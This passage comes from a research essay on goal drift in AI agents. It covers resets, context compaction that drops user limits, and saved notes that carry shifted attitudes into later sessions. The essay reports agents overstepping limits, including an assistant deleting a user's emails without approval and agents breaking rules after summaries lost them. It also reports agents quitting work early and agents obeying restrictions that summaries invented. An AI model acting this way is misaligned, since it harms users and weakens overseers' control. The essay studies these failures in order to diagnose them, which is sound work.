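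These comparisons test when to reset but can't show whether the reset itself helps, because each reset also produces a second reply to the same turn. The experiment had no condition in which the model replied again from the same context. Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of drift, since the coding agent could move on to the tax file without any rise in entropy.

### What a new attempt changes

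A new attempt also gives the model another chance to succeed by luck. GPT-4o solved 59.1% of the tasks when they were given in pieces. If every task had the same chance of success, a second conversation in pieces would have raised the share solved at least once to 83%, which is more than the final restatement achieved. If GPT-4o always solved some tasks and never solved the others, a second conversation would have added nothing. The actual gain would fall between these two cases. Across the 15 models, the average gap between good and bad runs of the same task was about 50 points.

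When an engineer resets agents only after seeing them fail, some would have done better on a second try anyway, as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. A retry from the same context is therefore the right control. The main comparison by Laban and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because they started every condition from scratch and averaged over many runs.

A reset removes the agent's bad habits, but it also removes outside pressure, such as the colleague's complaint, and useful information, such as which fixes have already failed. Losing that information can lower the agent's performance enough to hide an improvement in how well it keeps to its goal.

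Cutting only part of the context has similar problems, as with the sliding window in the running-sum experiment. Neither a cut nor a reset undoes the changes to the files, and those changes can also lead the agent back to "billing".

### Separating the causes step by step

An experimenter can separate these effects by replaying a drifting run from one saved state and removing one thing at a time. The table shows how this might work for the coding agent at step 100, using invented percentages. Each percentage is the share of replays in which the agent edits "billing" again within the next ten steps.

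| Test | Agent's own turns | Other messages and tool results | Files | Edits "billing" again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry from the same context | Kept | Kept | Changed | 70% |
| Remove only the agent's turns | Neutral text of the same length | Kept | Changed | 45% |
| Remove everything but the goal | Gone | Gone | Changed | 30% |
| Also restore the environment | Gone | Gone | Restored | 10% |

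The agent edited "billing" in the original run but in only 70% of simple retries. Comparing that one run with the last row would therefore overstate the reset's effect by 30 points. Of the other 60 points, 25 come from removing the agent's turns, 15 from removing everything else in the context, and 20 from restoring the files. The 10% rate that remains after the reset could be due to a standing disposition or an ambiguous limit.

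The second test must remove not only the agent's turns but also any tool results that show the forbidden edits, or the edits will stay in the context.

The third test doesn't separate two possible explanations, because it both removes the colleague's message and moves the goal much closer to the next action. The experimenter could separate them by first deleting only the colleague's message. Arike and colleagues ran a version of the third test in which they emptied the context but kept the old portfolio, and their agents then barely drifted in what they bought.

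The order of the steps also matters, as it did when models and records were exchanged. An experimenter with the budget should therefore also try the full context with restored files.

All four groups need to face the same temptation. An agent given only its goal may spend ten steps reading files and never reach the failing test, which would make the reset look more effective than it is. Giving every group the same current test result would solve this, but it would also keep one piece of the old context. Distinguishing the 45% in the second test from the 30% in the third would take about 160 replays of each.

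### What developers report

Developers often rely on fresh starts, usually without such controls. Laban and colleagues mention that users of Cursor, a coding tool, recommend opening new conversations as often as possible. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) would rather give a new agent an explicit document than compact the old session, partly because it is hard to see what a compacted session has kept. The old agent restates the original goal and summarizes its work. The developer then reviews the result, questions assumptions and sometimes changes direction before the new agent starts. This sounds like good practice, but the new agent gets a reminder and a human review as well as a clean context, so its success is weak evidence for the effect of any one of them.

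Anthropic has published the most detailed reports, and its advice has changed with its models. In September 2025, it said compaction was typically the first thing to try. Two months later, its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described problems that fresh starts can cause. A new instance might inherit a half-built feature, or see that earlier instances had made progress and declare the whole job done.

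A third failure occurs as the context fills up. Anthropic's 2026 article on building whole applications reports that some models begin to wrap up their work too early as they approach what they take to be their context limit, a behaviour it calls "context anxiety". This was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction alone did not fix it and resets became essential. The behaviour had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's engineer removed the resets and let the agents work in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

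Finishing early can be a form of goal drift, since the agent stops pursuing the features it was asked to build. But neither dilution nor self-conditioning explains it very well. The agent may remember every feature and have made no mistakes, and still stop because it expects to run out of context. The difference between the two Claude models suggests that some models are disposed to stop early when their context is nearly full. It is less clear why compaction didn't help, since it also frees up context. Perhaps the agent could still tell from the summary that it had been working for a long time.

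Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that engineers ran the same harness with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and found that the resets had become "dead weight" on Opus 4.5. But if the resets were still switched on, the fact that Opus 4.5 didn't finish early doesn't show that they were unnecessary, because the resets had also stopped Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early. The continuous sessions in the other report are better evidence, but those agents also worked in a new harness with a separate planner and evaluator.

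Reports like these can show that a failure happens and that a model can sometimes manage without a remedy. For instance, one agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built software coherently for more than two hours without the work being split into the smaller stages that its predecessor had needed. But neither report gives failure rates for resets and compaction, and developers are more likely to write about dramatic failures and successful fixes than about changes that made no difference.

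The engineer behind the application-building harness had the same difficulty. After removing many parts at once, he could no longer match its earlier performance or tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. Anthropic could test early finishing the same way by running Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the same set of applications with resets, with compaction and with neither, and counting the features each left unbuilt. It could also give some copies a false figure for the space remaining and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If those copies stopped earlier when the figure was lower, the cause would be the expected limit rather than the length of the text.

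## Experiments that summarize the context

Compaction is the hardest remedy to interpret because it shares effects with all the others. Like truncation, it shortens the context and removes the agent's exact words. The summary may omit the goal, or restate it prominently as a reminder would. It may also present the agent's drifted view of the task as fact, since the model that writes the summary is usually the one that has drifted.

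### One compaction, four possible summaries

Suppose the limit to "reports" was in the user's first message instead of the system prompt, so the harness doesn't preserve it. At step 100, a compaction replaces the whole conversation with a summary. The table shows four summaries the model might write.

| | Summary | The limit | The forbidden edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Change files only in reports. Report dates are done. I also changed billing, which breaks this limit." | Kept | Kept, as violations |
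| B | "Report dates are done and the report tests pass. Next: check the report headings." | Dropped | Dropped |
| C | "Report dates are done. I updated billing to match. Next: the tax file in billing." | Dropped | Turned into a plan |
| D | "Change files only in reports, or in billing where they share dates. Next: the tax file." | Rewritten | Turned into permission |

All four summaries shorten the context by about the same amount. After summary A, the agent will probably return to "reports". But the summary also acts as a strong reminder, so an engineer who attributes the return to the shorter context could easily be wrong.

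Summary B might produce the same good behaviour for a while, because it gives the agent no reason to open "billing". But the next time a test fails because of that folder, the context will contain no instruction to stay out of it.

After summary C, the agent is following a plan without ever having seen the limit. It edits the tax file, which makes the drift seem to have survived the compaction. With summary D, it would confidently give the wrong limit in a recall probe and believe it was obeying the user.

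### What happens when the limit is missing

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of dropping a limit. Five models worked on simulated jobs, such as preparing to undo a faulty software release. In that job, the agent was supposed to wait for the release owner's approval before undoing anything, but the simulation let it go ahead without approval. The table covers four such jobs.

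| What the agent could read | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0 of 100 |
| A summary that kept the limits | 0 of 100 |
| A summary without the limits | 87 of 100 |

The summaries that kept the limits also shortened the history, so shortening alone did not cause the violations. But Ying and colleagues left the limits out on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often real summaries omit them.

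The 87% is also on the high side, because it comes from four jobs in which violations were already common. Across all ten jobs in that part of the study, the rate was 62% without the limits and 0% with them. But in six other jobs, agents that could still read their limits broke them in 28 of 300 runs when a forbidden action was available.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, let models write the summaries themselves, under a tight word limit. Seven models worked on nine tasks that each had a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A later request invited the agent to break the rule. No agent did so with the full history, but 30% did after one round of summarizing. When Chen never gave the agents the rule, 47% took the forbidden action.

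For each of 81 compactions, three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether the summary had kept the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 cases where the summary dropped it. The 40% rate is fairly close to the 47% for agents that never had the rule, so an agent whose summary drops a rule seems to act much as if it had never received it. The missing text can explain these violations without any change in the agent's priorities.

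Summaries that keep the rule might also be better in other ways, so Chen edited the summaries as well. With GLM-5.1 as the agent, violations occurred in 60% of runs when the summary lacked the rule and in 0% when the rule was restored to the same summary.

The harm depended on where the rule appeared and what it covered. On a set of company-specific rules, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, but not at all when it was in a system prompt that the harness preserved. Violations rose much less for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing someone's social security number, because training builds those rules into the weights, which summarizing the context doesn't change.

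### The summarizer and the agent

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, much as other researchers exchanged records between agents. The table shows how often the acting model then broke a company-specific rule. Each cell covers 15 runs.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
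| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depend on both the summarizer and the agent, although Chen attributes them to the summarizer alone. The summarizer matters more, and GLM-5.1's apparent reliability clearly owes a lot to its own good summaries. But after reading DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 runs and Claude in only 5. Once a summary has dropped the rule, whether the agent breaks it depends on how that agent behaves by default.

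When one agent drifts after compaction and another stays on goal, the second may just write better summaries, so the result doesn't show that it has a stronger tendency to pursue its goal. Having both agents continue from the same summary would show whether the summaries caused the difference.

### How often summaries lose limits

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real coding sessions between a person and an agent. An LLM extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and a judge model checked whether the next summary kept them. It found that about 81% were kept, while a judge from a different model family put the figure at 75.5%.

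| Kind of constraint | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| Feature requirements (what to build) | 6.2% |
| Process instructions (how to work) | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusions (what to leave alone) | 36.8% |
| All seven categories | 19% |

The coding agent's task, a new date format for the reports, is a feature requirement, and its limit is a scope exclusion. A typical summary is therefore much more likely to omit the limit than the task. If the limit is missing, the agent will keep working productively without knowing where to stop.

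Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizer keeps what the agent needs to continue, which doesn't include its limits. The agent can infer much of what the user wanted built from the files, but not which folders were off limits. Some losses may be harmless, since an instruction such as "run the tests before you go on" can expire. The 269 constraints are spread over seven categories, so the figures for the smaller categories are rough.

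Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found far heavier losses. They inserted constraints such as "Don't write my phone number into any file" into long conversations, then compacted the conversations with several methods. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. Of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in reports of software problems, no method kept more than 28.6%.

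These figures are hard to reconcile with 81%, but the summaries were very different. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, which reduced about 100,000 tokens to several hundred. In one of their datasets, about 90% of constraints survived when the conversation was only 10,000 tokens long and the summary was nearly as long as those of the longer conversations. Chen likewise found that cutting the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15 lowered the survival of rules from 88% to 23%. Survival rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the summaries compressed the text.

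Losing a constraint doesn't always lead to a violation. One method kept fewer than 1% of the natural constraints, yet the model that read its output still picked the compliant option 80% of the time in a two-choice test. It picked that option 98% of the time when the constraint was added back. Many of these constraints presumably required something the model would have done anyway.

### The deleted emails

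In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger a compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted.

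Yue's account is the main evidence for this explanation, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the explanation to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a possible alternative, another user's suggestion that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after several messages telling it to stop, unless those messages didn't reach the model while it was working.

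Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, went through 460 emails under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, a compaction replaced the history, and the user asked the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before the compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

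Those 100 sessions came from 20 runs, each with one summary that the researchers continued in five ways. The clean record before compaction therefore covers only 20 runs. Five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the instruction in the first message after the same summaries. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Missing text therefore explains much of the problem but perhaps not all of it. One summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and an agent that gets a reminder after a summary like that has conflicting instructions. In one of the remaining failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email.

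The 13 sessions don't prove that the summaries were the cause, though, because no agent continued from the same point with its full history. An agent that has finished reading an inbox may be more likely to start deleting, whether or not anyone has summarized its work.

### What a summary has to leave out

*KVMem* (2026) formalizes the basic problem: two different histories can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂), so the model can't tell from the summary which one took place. Suppose the user told a coding agent at step 20 that it could edit "billing" in one history, but never did in the other. Both histories could be summarized as "I updated billing to match." Nothing in the context would then show whether the next edit is allowed.

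Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, showed that the problem of summarizing a context is equivalent to one-way communication. One party sends a single message of limited length, and a second party must use it to answer a question that the first didn't know in advance. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so.

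Suppose a project has 20 folders and the user has separately allowed or forbidden edits to each. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of permissions, about a million. A summary that can answer any later question about the permissions without error must be different for each set, so it needs at least 20 bits. Tirmazi and colleagues found that with 15,000 recorded items, Anthropic's compaction service did little better than random guessing on questions about which items were on the list.

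However, the theory doesn't explain the loss of a single limit, because the summaries had room for the rules and their writers included other things instead. "Change files only in reports" is five words long. When Chen had the harness store the rules separately and add them back word for word after each compaction, they took up about 47 tokens and the ordinary violations stopped. Wang and colleagues also kept over 90% of constraints by listing them separately.

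### Losses over repeated summaries

Long tasks go through many compactions, and each new summary builds on the last. If a limit had an 81% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it would have a 53% chance of surviving three and a 12% chance of surviving ten.

The real chance probably changes from one round to the next. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) followed 20 project constraints through three rounds. The summaries kept 91% after the first, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. A steady 91% per round would have left 75%, so the later rounds lost a larger share of the remaining constraints than the first did. This may be because the history was more compressed by then (31-fold in total after the third round, compared with 9-fold after the first).

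In experiments by Salle and colleagues, summaries also lost more of the agents' rules with repeated summarizing. The agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

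Part of that rise may come from which models compacted most often. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only 0.51. The runs that reached a thirtieth compaction probably came mostly from the GPT models, which averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. If only GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the thirtieth, the average at that point would be near 2.73 even if its summaries never got worse. A separate curve for each model would show how much of the rise comes from summaries getting worse.

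An agent has no obvious way to recover a rule lost in compaction unless the user repeats it or a copy remains in the system prompt or a file. In Chen's tests, the share of violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds of it. An engineer who plots violations against time could mistake this rise for slow dilution, even though each loss is sudden.

### Summaries that add instructions

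A summary can cause an agent to fail even when the original task stays in the context. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied agents that used simulated apps and whose context kept the task word for word through every compaction. They traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused it to fail. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary.

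In 15 of these runs, the summary changed the meaning of the task. For instance, one user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a plan to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In five other runs, the summary added something to deliver that the task didn't call for, such as a final answer.

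Loss of the goal text can't explain these failures. The summaries may have caused them, but the same model wrote the summary and then acted on it. A model that misreads "as per their request" while summarizing might also misread it while working from the full history. In a stronger test, deleting entries that had no source in the apps' output or the previous summary raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9% across four combinations of model and benchmark. So the unsupported entries do some harm, though the test doesn't show how many of the 29 failures they caused.

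Min and Chen also report that 86% of the entries under "pending user asks" had no source. This figure overstates how much the summarizer made up, because the user's own prompt didn't count as a source, so an entry that repeated the request correctly could still be counted as having no source.

The unsupported entries followed a different pattern from lost rules. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and plans reappeared in the next summary, but each summary contained around four of them because the model kept writing new ones. Compaction prompts encourage this. Min and Chen collected 29 such prompts from widely used agents, and 21 of them included a request for decisions or next steps.

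Invented content can also make an agent too cautious. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes a summary that turned one rejection into a general requirement for approval that wasn't in the official record. It also cites a report by OpenAI in which an agent obeyed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. Replaying the runs with the invented rule neutralized made the resulting actions less common in every main set of replays, but the difference was not significant in any single set.

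A coding trace in *Slipstream* (2026) is closer to the "billing" example. The summary turned a targeted fix into an instruction to remove every call to a certain function, and the agent made changes the user had never requested. The agent was following the instructions in the summary, so the compaction caused the drift.

Summaries also make guesses look like established facts. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, summarized each history part-way through and let the agent continue. The agent still had the original instructions but solved only 56.7% of the tasks on average. In about half of the failures, the summary had treated an open question as answered, and in about a quarter it had distorted a goal or constraint.

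The fall to 56.7% somewhat overstates the damage, because the agent had only as many actions left as the recorded successful run had used, so a slightly longer route would count as a failure even with the full history. When the context was compacted a quarter of the way through coding tasks, agents did about as well without a summary (66.7%) as with one (64.0%), because their earlier work was still in the files.

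### The same decision with three histories

Final scores combine the effect of a summary with the effects of everything that happens afterwards. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, avoided this problem by stopping recorded runs at one decision and changing only the history before it. They chose the last decision of each run, when the agent should finish, and sampled ten next actions with each kind of history. The table gives the results for a context budget of 2,000 tokens.

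| History before the decision | Agent finished | Finished in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| Only the most recent turns | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |

The agent more often kept working on a finished task when it had a summary than when it had a truncated history. Both had the same length limit, so length doesn't explain the difference. Truncation keeps the agent's latest actions and their results in order, while a summary describes them. But this test favours truncation, because the evidence that a task is finished is usually in the last few turns. Over whole runs with the same limit, agents with summaries solved 72.8% of tasks, while agents with truncated histories solved 42.2%.

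In a second test, Min and colleagues sampled 24 actions for each of four contexts. One was the full history, which served as the reference. The other three started from an older summary: one added the recent events word for word, one added nothing, and one merged those events into a new summary. They used total variation distance to measure how far each of the three moved the agent's choices from the reference. For example, if the agent chooses "finish" 80% of the time and "search again" 20% with the full history, but 60% and 40% with another context, the distance is 0.2.

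| Recent events | Distance from the full history |
|---|---|
| Word for word | 0.149 |
| Merged into the summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

Leaving the events out added 0.140 to the distance, and summarizing them added 0.084. By this measure, the summary preserved about 40% of the recent events' effect on the agent's next action. Min and colleagues note that they can't fully separate missing information from information that the agent had but failed to use.

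For the coding agent, the recent event might be a message at step 98 telling it to leave "billing" alone. A summary at step 100 could mention that message and still weaken it. But these experiments measured whether agents finished tasks and which actions they chose, so they don't show that corrections about goals fade at the same rate.

### Drift before and after a compaction

When an agent keeps to its goal until a compaction and strays right after it, the engineer should first check whether the summary lost text. In *Slipstream*, most of the deviations caused by compaction errors appeared within a few steps. The engineer can read the summary, if the product allows it, then add the missing limit and replay the next steps. If the drift stops, the limit was probably missing or distorted, although adding it also reminds the agent, which could itself stop the drift. Running a second copy from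 the same point with its full history can help show whether the agent would have strayed without the compaction, since it may have been about to meet the failing test anyway.

A summary that omits a rule could be a result of drift as well as a cause. In the runs that Salle and colleagues studied, cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't have started it. They suggest that an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down.

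Drift that continues after a faithful summary is harder to explain. Dilution is a less likely cause, because the context is now short and the limit is close to the next action. But the agent may misread the limit, give it less weight or have a standing disposition to ignore it. The summary may also describe the forbidden edits, which could influence the agent much as the original record did, and the half-converted files are still there.

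### Changing the goal and the record separately

A crossed design could separate the effect of losing the limit from the effect of the agent's own record. As before, the limit starts in the user's message, where a summary can drop it. The experimenter compacts the coding agent's run at step 100 and writes four summaries of equal length. Two keep the limit and two drop it. Within each pair, one summary includes the fact that the agent edited "billing", and the other replaces this with neutral text. The percentages below are invented and show how often the agent might edit "billing" again within ten steps.

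| | Forbidden edits reported | Forbidden edits neutralized |
|---|---|---|
| Limit kept | 30% | 10% |
| Limit dropped | 85% | 50% |

Both lost text and the agent's past conduct matter here, since the two columns would match if lost text were the only cause, and the two rows would match if only past conduct mattered. The 10% that remains with a clean, faithful summary must have some other cause, such as the half-converted files. Ying and colleagues varied only whether the limits were present, so their experiment corresponds to a single column of this table.

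The neutral version still has to match the changed files in "billing". It could say that a colleague, rather than the agent, changed the date function. But this might also suggest that edits to "billing" are acceptable, so the experimenter should run another set with the files restored and no mention of the edits.

None of the four summaries should include a next step, because a line like "Next: the tax file in billing" is an instruction as well as a report of past conduct. A fifth version could add that line to the faithful summary to measure its effect. If the agent then edits the tax file much more often, the plan is causing the drift to continue even though the agent can still see the limit.

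Reliably distinguishing 30% from 10% would take about 60 replays of each version. The replays should come from many different drifting runs, because 60 replays of one summary would mostly measure the effect of that summary's wording.

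## Evidence of drift that survives a fresh start

As explained earlier, a fresh copy with the same weights can repeat the old agent's drift only if something from the old run reaches it or if the leaning was in the weights all along. Even a real change of preference may therefore not survive a reset. Researchers have found some evidence of both ways that drift can recur. They have also found large shifts of belief and character within a single context. These look like changed preferences, but a reset should remove them.

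No published study appears to have given the same drifted agent both a reminder and a full reset, so the evidence comes from experiments that each test part of the prediction.

### Notes from overworked agents

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested whether the notes that agents save for later sessions can also pass on attitudes. Each agent was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarize a technical document under a strict rubric. In the light version, a manager quickly accepted the work with clear feedback. In the grinding version, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining why. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manner and the threat of replacement. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and each agent then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

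After grinding work, the models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, for example by agreeing that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and the manager's manner made no large difference. The shifts were small, roughly 2% to 5% of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest, in Sonnet, was still 0.6 standard deviations, because the models' answers varied little between sessions.

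In a smaller follow-up, agents did the same job and then wrote a note to a future instance that would work in a different setting. New agents read these notes and did the light version of the job. When the notes came from agents that had done the grinding work, the new agents' survey answers leaned the same way as their predecessors', even though their own work had been easy and the notes rarely mentioned politics. The new agents had none of the old context, so the shift must have come through the notes.

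The later instances gave different answers to survey questions on topics like labour unions and redistribution, but nobody measured whether their next summaries followed the rubric. One note by Gemini 3 Pro advised the next agent to "simply execute the task as given", which would, if anything, keep that agent on its task. Some of the agents' writing also showed awareness of being in a study, which may have affected their answers.

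Imas and colleagues didn't test a reminder. They deliberately left the reset incomplete by letting the new agents read the notes. Deleting the notes should end the shift.

### Saved claims in later conversations

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, ran a larger test of how an agent's notes affect its answers after a fresh start. In a first chat, a user pressed a dubious claim on the agent, such as that people should catalogue and keep everything and that throwing things away is never right. The researchers then wiped the conversation but kept any files the agent had written. In a second chat, the user made neutral requests, such as asking for a decluttering guide for new clients. An LLM judge scored whether the answers still relied on the claim. The study covered 16 models, each on two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

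The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. When the claim wasn't saved, nothing from the first chat could have reached the second, so the new questions and the model's own tendencies must have produced those answers. Measuring drift after a reset requires a baseline like this, because a fresh coding agent might also edit "billing" for reasons unrelated to the previous agent.

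The agents chose what to save, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. An easily persuaded model might both save more claims and agree with them more readily in a new chat. But the gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when they compared runs with the same model and framework.

They also tried several remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim.

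| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| An instruction to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

These improvements look small because MiniMax-M3 seldom saved the claim, doing so in 22.8% of runs on Hermes-Agent. Across all subjects, later answers relied on the claim 35.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% when the agent had saved nothing. This implies a rate of about 53% when the agent had saved the claim. Removing every note could therefore lower the overall rate by only about five points. Two requests to fix the notes lowered it by that full amount, to 29.9%.

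Oddly, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after those two requests. Perhaps the agent had written a correction beside them. The most effective remedy was a general instruction that didn't mention the claim. So drift carried by notes can survive a fresh start and still respond to an instruction, which we wouldn't expect from a deep change of preference.

Notes can also make a passing remark sound like a rule. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, such as by recording an opinion as a stable preference or a standing procedure. The coding agent might turn the colleague's complaint about invoices into "Invoice dates should match report dates". A fresh copy that follows this note would be obeying what looks like an instruction.

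### From answers to actions

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that stored text can change an agent's actions as well as its answers. The researchers gave agents a professional task along with memories of a user's unrelated personal preferences. The memories still affected the values the agents entered when using a tool. The researchers refined each scenario until any such effect would be clearly measurable, so the study shows that the effect can occur but not how often. It also tested only one tool and one turn at a time, which leaves open whether a memory could redirect an agent over a long task.

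A note can strongly affect an agent that has no other source. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) replaced one correct memory with a distorted one and kept the rest of the context the same, which raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models. Stored memories also changed when a model rewrote them repeatedly. In one example, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she "is actively building" it. These were errors of fact, but repeated rewriting could also turn a note such as "Ask whether billing is allowed" into "Billing is allowed."

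### Restoring the instructions but keeping the memory

A small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) comes closest to testing both remedies on one agent. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its instructions included a self-description that emphasized caution and uncertainty. Tallam replaced this description with one that emphasized quick, decisive answers. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it could save these interactions to memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memory.

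GPT-4.1 scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous questions, such as whether to install a security fix before all the data was in.

| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of them remained after the original text returned:

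(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Restoring the original text is a stronger intervention than a reminder because it also removes the conflicting text, yet about two thirds of the shift remained. A full reset would have cleared the memory too, but the model would then have received exactly the same input as in the first row. As Tallam notes in the plan for a larger study, the result is therefore known in advance, apart from random variation.

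The 0.68 is a rough figure because it comes from five questions and one judge. The memory also recorded that users liked fast, confident answers, which gave the agent a reason to stay decisive. If the agent was taking those users' wishes into account, it may have been resolving a conflict between two instructions without any change in its own priorities.

A later pilot dropped the judge and measured how far each answer's meaning was from that of a control answer. After the original self-description returned, an average of 78% of that distance remained for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But this time the memory consisted of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, which gave the agent no reason to be decisive. Any extra text might have moved the answers as far, and Tallam accepts that the pilot can't rule this out. The control's distance was zero only because the study compared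 each control answer with itself. The larger study is to include neutral filler of the same length, which would show how much of the distance comes from extra text alone.

### Leanings that were there from the start

A fresh copy may also repeat the old agent's behaviour because every copy has the same tendency. Giving a fresh agent the same choice straight away checks for this, as with the coding agent's failing test.

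The coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues comes close to this test. For each of three pairs of values, they wrote two opposite rules and tested each rule with and without code comments arguing against it. In the privacy pair, for example, one rule required the agent to pass on raw user records and the other to anonymize them. The 12 requests came in random order, so behaviour on the first one shows how a fresh agent responds to a typical request.

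GPT-5 mini almost always passed on raw records as instructed when there were no comments, but it nearly always broke the rule when comments appealed to privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, abandoning the privacy rule when comments argued that raw data was more useful. The models worked under the same rules and saw comments from the same pool, so the difference in direction must come from the models. This partly answers the earlier worry that comments in favour of privacy or security may have been more persuasive.

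But the leaning alone did not produce the violations. GPT-5 mini had it from the start of each run and still followed the efficiency rule at first, though by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. Nobody tried a reset part-way through a run, but each run began with a fresh agent and ended the same way. A reset would probably restore compliance for a few requests and then lead to the same drift, as long as the comments stayed in the code.

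The first and ninth requests are not fully comparable, because by the ninth the agent has seen more comments and changed more files. The comments also varied, from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about regulators. A fairer test would give a fresh agent the ninth request with the same files and comments but without the earlier conversation. If the fresh agent broke the rule at once, the earlier conversation would not be needed to explain the drift.

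Rising violations don't always reflect a leaning. One rule required the agent to put test passwords in the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left them out even without comments against the rule, but an LLM judge that looked for clear intent did not count these omissions as deliberate. The agents may have failed to follow the instruction.

### Shifts of belief within one context

A reset should undo the opinion changes that Geng and colleagues measured after debates and reading, but they did not test this. They also leave open how long the changes last and whether later conversation could counteract them.

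Their results suggest that removing the obvious cause may not be enough. In one test with three conservative texts and ten political questions, Grok 4 changed its stated position in 90% of cases. It did so just as often when the researchers masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. When it saw only ten of those sentences, it still changed its position in 77% of cases. Different parts of a text can apparently each be enough to shift a model's answers. If the same is true of agents, deleting the colleague's complaint might not change the coding agent's priorities.

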